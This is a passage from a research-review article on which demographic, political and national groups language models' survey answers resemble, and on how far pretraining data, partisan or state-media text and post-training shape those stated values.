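For Model A, the running totals are 25, 50 and 75 percent, against 40, 70 and 90 percent for graduates. The differences add up to 50 points, or 0.50, and 1 − 0.50/3 is 0.83.

Model A answers at random, but it appears to share the views of people without degrees because their answers are spread more evenly than those of graduates. Model B favours stricter rules, and its answers are closer to those of graduates than to those of people without degrees. But it puts so much probability on one answer that it matches graduates less closely than Model A does. Both problems affect the published results.

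### What OpinionQA found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, all now obsolete. Four were base models and five were tuned, meaning they had also gone through post-training. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-003, the most recent tuned model in the study.

| Group of Americans | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
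|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

All four base models gave answers closest to those of moderates and of people with low incomes, and closer to those of less educated groups than of more educated ones. Among the tuned models, only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gave answers closest to those of both liberals and the highest earners. Even their answers were closer to those of conservatives on some topics, such as religion.

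The base models' answers resembled those of poorer and less educated Americans, which is hard to explain if models simply inherit the views of Wikipedia's editors or of programmers. In that case, the base models should already have leaned towards educated liberals. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that base models resemble one another because they learn from similar snapshots of the internet, and so from similar writers. But no survey of contributors indicates that poorer and less educated Americans write most of the internet, so the result is puzzling whichever sources matter most.

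Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, offer a simpler explanation. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and found that the models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. When they averaged each model's answers over many orders of the options to cancel this out, the base models' answers were almost evenly split, whatever the question. For example, most people say they didn't give birth in the past year, but a base model divided its probability about equally between yes and no.

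A model that splits its answers evenly will seem most like whichever group is most divided. Among the ideology, religious and income groups in the Pew polls, moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with low incomes gave the most evenly spread answers. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models resemble these same groups. People aged 65 and over and widowed people gave the least evenly spread answers among the age and marital status groups, and they were among the groups that every model matched poorly.

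If this explanation is right, OpinionQA's base models had not absorbed the outlook of poorer Americans, but they hadn't shown any sign of absorbing the outlook of Wikipedia's editors either. The finding doesn't give the simple account the support people might have expected. It doesn't disprove that account, because a model can learn opinions that a bare multiple-choice question fails to bring out.

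The tuned model text-davinci-003 was less similar to liberals than davinci was, at 0.721 against 0.774. It came closest to liberals only because its similarity to conservatives was even lower. Like Model B, it put most of its probability on one option, typically more than 99 percent. Its approval of Joe Biden was also above 99 percent, far more uniform than the views of actual Democrats. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that post-training amplified imbalances between groups' opinions in the tuning data, which can exaggerate a lean in this way.

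### Newer base models

Recent base models do better than chance when they can answer in their own words. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three of them, including two sizes of Olmo 3, with their tuned versions. Each base model continued a mock interview, and another model sorted its replies into the survey's four answer options. The researchers asked 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey, both with and without a description of the interviewee.

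The base models' answers were closer to the public's than the tuned models' were in every case. Measured by Wasserstein distance, they were also closer than an even split across the answer options in 20 of 21 comparisons. On a stricter measure that gives no credit for near misses, they were closer in only 11. The base models evidently captured roughly where opinion lay but often got the proportions wrong.

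In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) set a harder test by describing real World Values Survey respondents to models and asking them to predict each person's answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B was right 50.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.6 percent for always choosing the most common answer to each question. Its answers also varied 1.22 times as much as people's, so some of that variety was probably noise.

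Noise can look like moderation on political tests too. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by David Rozado, who found in 2024 that most chatbots leaned left on such tests while base models were comparatively neutral. But *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of small tuned models, warns against reading a score near the centre as centrism, because a model whose answers don't depend on what the questions mean also scores near the centre.

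No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to rank the groups whose opinions a base model most resembles when it isn't told whom to imitate. The main evidence is still OpinionQA's ranking, which is based on obsolete models and a method that favours groups whose opinions are evenly divided.

### Which countries models resemble

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. They tested one tuned model from Anthropic and found that its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

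Even a high similarity allowed large disagreements. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose a strong economy, whereas the model gave that answer a probability of about 1 percent.

The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Its answers moved towards that country's, and sometimes overshot. About 31 percent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, but when the model answered as a Russian, it gave that option a probability of 74 percent. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of that language's speakers. A base model might have responded differently, because a question in Russian is a strong clue that a Russian will answer it, whereas an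 assistant may keep answering as the same character in any language.

Two other early studies reached similar conclusions with OpenAI's models. *Which Humans?* (2023), by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, compared 1,000 GPT-3.5 answers per question with survey data from 65 nations, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). The model most resembled people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) asked five GPT models ten questions from international values surveys and placed the results on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, whose axes run from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values. The models' answers fell near those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of countries with the later models, but did not remove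 the Western lean.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 tuned models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four from China, all landed in the half that emphasises self-expression.

Tao and colleagues attributed the lean to training data, but Nguyen and Ahmad doubt this. They point out that Alibaba trained its Qwen models on a lot of Chinese text, yet the models did not move towards China on the map. AceGPT, a model trained further on Arabic text, refused to answer the question about national pride, so it had no position on the map. Both cases are weak evidence against the training-data explanation. The researchers asked every question in English, which may prompt a model to answer as English speakers do even if it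 was trained on a lot of Chinese text. AceGPT's refusal is little help in judging what it learned from Arabic text.

### Assistants in 2026

The fullest comparison with recent assistants is by Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They tested ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer releases have since overtaken. Each model answered 47 questions from the European Social Survey 20 times, without instructions to play a part. The researchers took its most common answer to each question and compared it with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel:

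similarity on a question = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of options

The models' overall averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. The table shows some of the differences between groups, averaged over the ten models and multiplied by 100.

| Models were closer to | Than to | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| People in Sweden | People in Bulgaria | 9.0 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 5.1 |
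| People most comfortable with their household income | People least comfortable with it | 3.9 |
| Women | Men | 1.0 |

Similarity also rose with education, and people with doctorates were noticeably closer to the models than people with master's degrees. Country alone explained about as much of the variation between individuals as all 15 social characteristics together, and giving each country the same social make-up barely changed the gaps between countries. But country explained much less for most of the models on the 21 questions that measure Schwartz's values, so the large national differences come partly from questions about current issues, such as gender equality.

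Some of these results are what one would expect if assistants took on the views of the people who write the heavily weighted sources, who are mostly well educated, but others are not. Men write most of Wikipedia and nearly all of Stack Overflow, but nine of the ten models were slightly closer to women. Models were also closer to people on farms and in the countryside than to people in big cities. As one might expect, people who spent the most time online had above-average similarity to the models, but so did people who spent little or no time online.

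Wightman and colleagues suggest that the gap between men and women, like the one between religious and secular people, may come from questions about gender equality and same-sex couples. Most models either refuse to answer these questions or support equal rights. A model trained mainly on text by men could therefore still give answers that are more common among women. The one-point gap is too small to support much of a theory, but the large male majority among authors has had no obvious effect on these answers.

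The scores are more useful for comparing groups than for comparing models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest overall similarity, but they were also the two models that tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. The researchers checked whether a preference for moderate or extreme answers explained the differences between groups, and found that it did not explain the main ones. They had to leave out eight questions that at least one model always refused to answer. Most of these concerned controversial topics or specific institutions, so the results are less informative about the subjects on which people disagree most.

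Newer models also resemble some groups of Americans more than others. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's answers to OpinionQA's questions had a similarity of 0.709 to Democrats' answers and 0.662 to Republicans'. The age gap is less consistent. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), five tuned models averaged 85.1 out of 100 for similarity to people aged 18 to 29 and 82.7 for people aged 65 and over. The gap was nearly seven points for a small OLMo 2 model but less than half a point for a version of Claude 3.5.

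### How much the wording matters

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between four lettered options, and its answers can change when they ask in another way. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested ten tuned models on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements with no neutral option. When the researchers didn't insist on a choice, three of the four GPT models never made one, and the model that chose most often did so only 76 percent of the time. Most earlier studies using this test had told models to choose. Without that instruction, the usual response was that an AI has no personal opinions, often followed by arguments for both sides.

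Even when a model did choose, small changes in wording affected its answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the researchers asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when they asked for its "view". Across ten such wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Its most extreme results were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the same test, but all ten were in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the chart.

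The researchers then had two models write short opinion pieces that took a clear side. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and a model from the French company Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement. This looks more like a habit of agreeing with multiple-choice statements than a change of politics, though many of the switches made the models appear more economically right-wing.

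Nguyen and Ahmad measured the same problem on the cultural map with a ratio:

noise ratio = (variation between repeated answers + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, meaning that the noise in one model's answers was larger than the typical difference between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings. Giving a model friendly or combative instructions instead of neutral ones moved it by up to 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other.

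A large ratio is strong evidence against claims that one model is more Western than another. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they all lean West, because the denominator shrinks and the ratio grows when models agree with one another. A shared lean can therefore be real even when the ranking of individual models is mostly noise.

### Comparisons with the writers themselves

Pew and the World Values Survey sample whole populations, so a match with college graduates doesn't show whether a model resembles the particular graduates who edit Wikipedia. Reddit allows a more direct test because its users publish their moral verdicts. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected posts from r/AmItheAsshole and the judgements in their comments. To prevent models from recognising the posts, they had GPT-4o mini retell each one as an ordinary dilemma, and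 kept only the 7.2 percent that it no longer identified as coming from the forum. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses posts from early 2025, which were less likely to be in existing training data.

Russo and colleagues asked ten models about 1,618 dilemmas, repeating each question as many times as Redditors had judged the dilemma. They compared the share of Redditors who called the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. If the shares were 60 and 90 percent, the gap was 30 points. The best individual models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of 25 points, and Claude models had an average gap of 28. Models matched Redditors closely when nearly all Redditors agreed. When opinion was almost evenly split, the gap for the GPT models grew to about 34 points, because they often gave the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable".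 Telling the models to answer as Reddit users of a particular age and gender did not improve on the best ordinary results.

The reasons showed the same narrowing. Nine of the ten values that models mentioned most were also among the Redditors' top ten, but the models' top ten made up 82 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35 percent for Redditors. Autonomy alone accounted for 22 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of the Redditors'.

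Any tuned model that gives the same answer each time would produce a similar pattern, so this result doesn't show that models learned the forum's majority view. They may have, especially since some datasets keep only the top-voted verdict. The study also can't establish whether models are closer to Redditors than to other people, because it has no comparison group. Such a difference would be hard to show with these dilemmas anyway, because Yudkin and colleagues' survey suggested that ordinary Americans' everyday morals are much like those on the forum.

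None of the population surveys in these studies sampled Wikipedia's editors or Stack Overflow's users as a group. To compare models with editors, researchers would need to ask a random sample of editors the same questions and give more weight to those who write more. They would also need a comparison group of non-editors with the same mix of age, gender, education and nationality. Without that group, a match with editors might only be a match with educated men. The most useful questions would be those on which the two groups disagree, but the differences may be small. If 60 percent of editors and 55 percent of non-editors favoured a policy, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, and the best survey of editors' politics so far had 118 replies.

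Researchers could start comparing models with programmers using existing data. Be'ery and Epstein used the European Social Survey to study software developers' values, and Wightman and colleagues put that survey's questions about Schwartz's values to ten models. If the models showed more concern for people in general and less for those close to them, as developers did in the early results, they would resemble developers in a way that education alone doesn't explain. But they might not resemble the smaller group of developers who write Stack Overflow answers.

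Even a close match wouldn't prove that models learned their priorities from developers' text. They could have learned the same priorities from journalists with similar views or from the people who rated the models' answers in post-training.

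## Whether the training text causes the resemblance

Researchers have tested in two ways whether training text causes such a resemblance. Some compare the slant of a training dataset with the slant of the model trained on it. These comparisons cover real pretraining data but can't establish a cause. Others train a model on extra text and check whether its answers change. These experiments can establish a cause, but so far they have added the text after pretraining.

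### Political slant in data and models

Ceron and colleagues took random samples from six datasets used to train three open models: Olmo 3, Pythia (from EleutherAI) and Falcon2 (from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi). They left out code, mathematics and non-English text, then had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The last column of the table shows how closely the stances in each dataset matched those of the model at that stage of training.

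| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
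| Preference judgements | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones everywhere, and by much more in the post-training data, but the labels contain many errors. On 2,923 American news articles that experts had rated, the two language models correctly labelled 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than the table shows. They also gave a political label to 14 percent of the neutral articles. That error rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since only 6 percent of the Dolma 3 sample got a political label. Even so, if the models mislabelled 2 percent of neutral pages, about a third of the political labels would be wrong.

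The researchers also estimated the imbalance by counting documents from 94 American news sites with known leanings. In Dolma 3, about 85 percent of these documents came from left-leaning sites. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 sites were left-leaning, so the figure would have been 79 percent even if every site had supplied the same number of documents.

To find out what the models favoured, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which match voters with parties. One statement was that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. The researchers varied the wording and the instructions, and sampled 2,160 answers per statement. They then gave each model a score on eight policy issues, from −1 if it always opposed a policy to 1 if it always supported it. For the datasets, another language model judged which documents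 supported or opposed each policy:

stance of the data = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

In the sample from The Pile, for example, 2,697 documents supported civil rights and protections for minorities and 887 opposed them, for a score of 0.51. On tougher policing and criminal justice, 1,140 documents were in favour and 1,568 against, for a score of −0.16.

Scores for data and model on the eight issues had an average correlation of 0.88 across seven pairs of dataset and model, five of which involve Olmo 3. Both the data and the models tended to favour welfare spending, environmental protection and international cooperation, and to oppose free-market economics and budget cuts.

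### Why the match is weak evidence

With only eight data points, the 95 percent confidence interval for Falcon2's correlation runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The eight issues also mostly divide along left-right lines. If a dataset and a model both lean left, both will score high on welfare and the environment and low on budget cuts and immigration limits, which alone is enough to produce a high correlation. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in overall level, so a model could be much further left than its training data and still correlate almost perfectly with it.

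A more serious problem is that the datasets resemble one another. Stances in the four pretraining and midtraining datasets correlated with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model that matches one of them will match the others too. If a model correlates with dataset A at r₁, and A correlates with dataset B at r₂, then the model's correlation with B can't be lower than

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

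The Olmo 3 base model correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.92, and Dolma 3 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.956. The model's correlation with RefinedWeb must therefore be at least 0.76, even though RefinedWeb is the training data for a different model, Falcon2. This is consistent with models learning their stances from web text in general, but it can't show that those stances come from anything distinctive about one mixture, such as the weight of Wikipedia or Reddit.

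Results for Olmo 2, the previous generation, also suggest that the balance of left and right documents is a poor guide to a model's stances. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 2.75 to 1 in its pretraining data and by 1.77 to 1 in Olmo 3's, but in an appendix Ceron and colleagues describe the two generations' results as very similar.

Pythia is the only model in the table whose correlation wasn't statistically significant. It was 0.66, and with eight data points it would have to reach about 0.71. The researchers attribute this to Pythia's many invalid answers, since it is a base model and often doesn't give usable ones. They may well be right, but Pythia is also the cleanest test of whether human-written pretraining text causes the resemblance. EleutherAI trained it only on The Pile, which dates from 2020, before chatbots were common. The Olmo 3 base model had already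 been midtrained on many machine-written questions and answers, so it could have picked up some of its stances from other assistants.

Ceron and colleagues classified the documents but did not examine who wrote them. A page that supports a carbon tax could come from a newspaper, a charity or a Reddit user, and a neutral summary may have a strongly partisan author. Even if the data's slant caused the model's, we would still need to know which writers gave the data its slant.

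### Opinions on Supreme Court cases

An earlier study, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025), had more data points and a comparison with the public. It used a survey about 32 US Supreme Court decisions. One question was whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court had ruled that they could not, and 77 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats agreed.

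The researchers asked eight tuned models the same questions, 30 times per case. They then searched five pretraining datasets for documents about each case, using keywords such as "lethal injection", and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. For two tuned versions of an early Olmo model, the answers correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with the ratings of documents from Dolma, the dataset used to pretrain them. Neither version's answers correlated significantly with those of the public, of Democrats or of Republicans.

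The slant of the documents accounts for between 30 and 40 percent of the variation in the Olmo models' answers, which is a lot for such a rough measure. But the match again isn't specific to a model's own data. Most of the models correlated with Dolma, including GPT-4o, whose training data is secret. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of the datasets. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned different views from text in other languages, and none of the five datasets would reveal this.

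Using language models to rate the documents is another weakness, because Llama 3 70B was also one of the eight models tested. If its ratings of ambiguous documents are skewed toward the opinions it expresses, and other models express the same opinions, then part of the correlation is between one language model and another. Its ratings of 80 documents correlated with human ratings at 0.68, so there could be many such errors. Ceron and colleagues' study has the same weakness, though they checked their stance labels against 200 documents labelled by people.

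Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' answers and their post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found their highest correlations with that data.

### Further training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) varied the training text by continuing the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text, one at a time. Three collections consisted of news articles, one each from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. The other three came from left-wing, right-wing and non-political subreddits. The collections were about the same size, and the researchers removed text that a classifier identified as hateful.

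They measured the effect with the Political Compass Test, which gives an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa predicts missing words instead of writing replies, so they gave it a sentence with a gap where "agree" or "disagree" would go and compared the probabilities of words with each meaning. Training on left-wing or right-wing text generally moved the models in that direction. The largest reported change came from training RoBERTa on left-wing subreddits, which moved its social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03.

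Most of the other changes were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news text moved them by 0.64 and 0.61. This fits the idea that a token of open argument shifts the opinions a model expresses more than a token of reporting does, although the subreddits and news outlets may also have differed in how partisan they were.

The experiment shows that text from a political community can change a model's stated values even when the text contains no instructions about how to answer. But Feng and colleagues selected communities for their politics and gave each model only one side. Real pretraining mixtures contain both left-wing and right-wing forums, along with far more text unrelated to politics. Röttger and colleagues also showed, with later models, that the Political Compass Test is an unreliable measure.

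Mixing in other text weakens this kind of effect. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, researchers tuned a model on 200 left-wing or 200 right-wing examples about economics, and its stances on other subjects shifted too. When they repeated the training with 200 extra examples on topics like programming and productivity, the left-wing version's stances still shifted on all ten other subjects, but only about half as far. The right-wing version's stances still shifted significantly on just two, the environment and science.

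A ratio of one political example to one neutral example is very concentrated compared with pretraining data, since 94 percent of the Dolma 3 sample was neutral. We can't extrapolate directly from one case to the other, because 6 percent of a pretraining dataset is still an enormous amount of political text. But the difference in concentration is a reason not to assume that a community's writing would have the same effect in a full mixture as it has by itself.

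### The same articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia

The best experiment on one of these heavily weighted sources compares Wikipedia with xAI's Grokipedia. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, found 52,304 political articles that exist in both. They trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions, and did the same with the larger Qwen3-32B. The training was otherwise identical. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of additional weights.

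The researchers then had each model debate the Political Compass Test's 62 statements with simulated users. Each user argued for or against a statement over five turns, using reasons typical of a particular political outlook. For example, a left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax increase, the first because it would burden workers and the second because the state is already too big. This design separates a preference for left-wing reasoning from agreement with left-wing policies.

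The table shows how many percentage points more likely the model was to end up accepting an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one, after adjusting for the position the user defended and how knowledgeable they seemed.

| Extra training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 14.3 |
| Wikipedia articles | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| Grokipedia articles | −1.2 | 0.1 |

Grokipedia almost entirely removed the advantage of left-wing users, and neither gap in the bottom row is significantly different from zero. Because the articles covered the same subjects, the difference between the Wikipedia and Grokipedia versions must come from what each encyclopedia includes, which sources it uses and how it phrases things. The effect is in the expected direction, since Grokipedia's political coverage is further to the right than Wikipedia's.

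The untuned Qwen3-8B behaved much like the version with extra Wikipedia training, but this doesn't show that Wikipedia caused Qwen3's original left lean. If Wikipedia were a strong source of the lean, more of it should have kept the gap at least as wide, and in both models the gap narrowed. Training an assistant on plain encyclopedia articles may weaken some of the habits it acquired in post-training, regardless of their content. Wikipedia may also be closer to the political centre than whatever gave Qwen3 its lean. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

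The extra text amounted to about 165 million tokens for Qwen3-8B, which would be only 0.003 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. It could have a large effect because it came after post-training, with nothing else mixed in. The same articles scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining might have had no measurable effect, or a more lasting one. Elbouanani and colleagues show that encyclopedia text can change a model's political behaviour, but they do not show how much of the original behaviour came from an encyclopedia.

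Their main measure also differs from stated values. A model might endorse the same policies as before and still become more open to right-wing arguments. And since a language model wrote Grokipedia, the comparison isn't between two communities of human authors.

### State media

Research on state media comes closest to tracing one kind of author all the way from the training data to the answers of commercial assistants. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies of whether governments influence models through the media they control.

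They began with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public multilingual dataset for pretraining. About 3.1 million of its documents, or 1.64 percent, shared distinctive phrases with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. That is roughly 41 times the rate at which documents matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, as many as 24 percent matched. So a source that makes up little of a dataset can still account for much of its text on one subject.

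The researchers gave commercial models the first halves of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed them correctly 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. Companies don't publish their training data, but these completions are evidence that the models were trained on state media text, either in the original or in copies.

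Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on state media. They then asked it questions in Chinese about China's leaders and politics. After only 6,400 documents, its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. The effect carried over to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. As in the other experiments, the new text came at the end of training, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much the same documents influence a model when they are mixed with the rest of its training data.

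The researchers then looked for the same pattern in commercial assistants by asking questions in both Chinese and English. Nine people who did not know the purpose of the comparison rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. Across 37 countries, models' answers about a government in the country's own language were more favourable where the media were less free. Writing for Good Authority, a political science website, the researchers reported the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

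State media may not be the only reason for this. In a country without a free press, private citizens may also criticise the government less in public, out of fear or because they believe what they read. A model trained on their posts would also favour the government. But the matching phrases and the experiment with Llama 2 make it hard to argue that state media contribute nothing.

The pattern fits Marks and colleagues' account of base models, since a question in Chinese suggests that the writer is Chinese, and state media wrote much of the Chinese text about politics. Post-training evidently doesn't remove this influence. In an earlier test, Durmus and colleagues found that translating questions didn't make a model's answers most similar to those of the language's speakers. The two results are compatible because a model can move towards a country's official views without coming close to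 its people's opinions.

State media makes up a much larger share of the web text in some smaller languages than in Chinese. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found 118 million state media articles in existing pretraining datasets, making up 17.8 percent of the web text in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian. States control some of these outlets more than others, so not all of this text is propaganda. But a developer who gives Uyghur more weight to represent its speakers would also give more weight to governments.

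State media should have more effect on models per token than Wikipedia or Reddit, because their content is coordinated. State outlets repeat the same phrases and positions across thousands of articles, and on some subjects they face little competition. Reddit's users disagree with one another, and Wikipedia's editors are supposed to leave their opinions out.

### How often an outlet appears

If models' preferences simply reflected what appears most often in their training data, counting mentions in that data should help to predict them. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested this with news outlets. They showed 12 models pairs of stories with the same content, attributed each story to a different outlet, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences and tended to rank the outlets in a similar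 order.

These preferences also affected choices between real articles. For 3,855 news events, the researchers gave models one article each from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing outlet. Most models favoured the left-wing and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but not the articles, the choices changed noticeably, and models chose right-wing stories more often under a left-wing or centrist name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference.

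The researchers then searched ten pretraining datasets for documents that mention an outlet together with the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few and ranked high.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the theory, that more mentions lead to more approval, but weak evidence against training text having any role. Criticism such as "Fox News has no journalistic standards" adds to the count just as praise does, and the count misses many documents that discuss an outlet's reliability without using the counted phrase. A better test would measure how favourably each dataset describes the outlets.

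Khan and colleagues also compared Meta's own assistant, built on the base model Llama 3.1 8B, with a version of the same base model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on its R1 model's output. The two models' preferences differed markedly, even though they had the same pretraining. Similar rankings across companies could therefore come from similar web data, as the researchers suggest, or from similar post-training.

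### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes how much weight one community gets in pretraining. To test that weight's effect, researchers would train several models from scratch on mixtures that differ only in how much text from one source, such as Reddit, is replaced with other text on the same subjects. They would ask the base models about issues on which Redditors differ from other people, give all the models identical post-training, and then ask again. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

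Liu and colleagues used a similar design for post-training. They trained three base models on sets of questions and answers in which one group's opinions made up 0 percent of the examples, then 10 percent, and so on up to 100 percent. Testing eleven shares is much more informative than comparing only the two extremes. In pretraining, the same approach could show whether a source needs a minimum share before it has any effect, and whether models exaggerate the majority view as they did in post-training.

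Li and colleagues and Aryabumi and colleagues have already trained models on different mixtures, but neither group tested the models' opinions. Where such models still exist, asking them survey questions would cost very little, which addresses the usual objection about cost that Xu and colleagues mention. The smallest models, such as the 30-million-parameter ones used to help choose Olmo 3's mixture, are probably too weak to give meaningful answers.

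A realistic experiment would have to detect small effects. Suppose, as before, that moral and political argument is ten times as common on Reddit as elsewhere, and that 63 percent of Reddit's arguments about a policy favour it, compared with 50 percent elsewhere.

| Reddit's mixture share | Reddit's share of the argument | Argument in favour of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 3% | 24% | 53% |
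| 6% | 39% | 55% |

Even if a base model reproduced these proportions perfectly, doubling Reddit's share from 3 to 6 percent would change its answers by only two percentage points. Researchers would need about 10,000 answers from each model to detect that change reliably on one question. Sampling those answers takes little compute, but two models trained on identical data can also differ by chance, for example because the data came in a different order. Researchers would therefore have to train several models at each share, which takes much more compute.

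Changing Reddit's share of the training text would also change the amount of informal argument in it, regardless of who wrote it. To isolate the authors' influence, researchers could hold Reddit's share constant and vary which users' comments are included. One model might be trained on comments about family disputes from communities with mostly American users, and another on comments about similar disputes from communities based in India. If the models then gave different advice about what adult children owe their parents, differences in subject or style would be a much less likely explanation.

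## What training after pretraining changes

A competing explanation is that a model's stated values come mainly from post-training, through the people and models that supply example answers and judgements and the aims developers write down. If that is right, changing Reddit's share of the pretraining mixture would hardly change those values.

### How examples and judgements change a model

Fine-tuning on example answers works much like pretraining. The model receives a question x with an example answer y, and training lowers

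loss = −log P(y | x)

which makes the example answer more probable. Values can enter through the choice of questions and through the answers. If most of the example answers about immigration set out both sides, the model learns to set out both sides, and if most of them support immigration, it learns to do that.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same question. A rater, who may be a person or another model, picks the better one. In the classic method, developers use these choices to train a reward model, which is a language model adapted to give each answer a score r:

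P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

They then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. If this worked perfectly, the result would be

new odds of A against B = old odds × e^(β × (r_A − r_B))

where β sets how hard the training pushes. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), aims at the same result but learns from the pairs without a separate reward model.

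On the invented home repair site, a base model given no information about the writer favoured stricter building rules 58 percent of the time. The table shows how the formula changes that figure.

| β × difference in reward | Raters prefer stricter rules | Raters prefer looser rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 58% |
| 1 | 79% | 34% |
| 3 | 97% | 6% |

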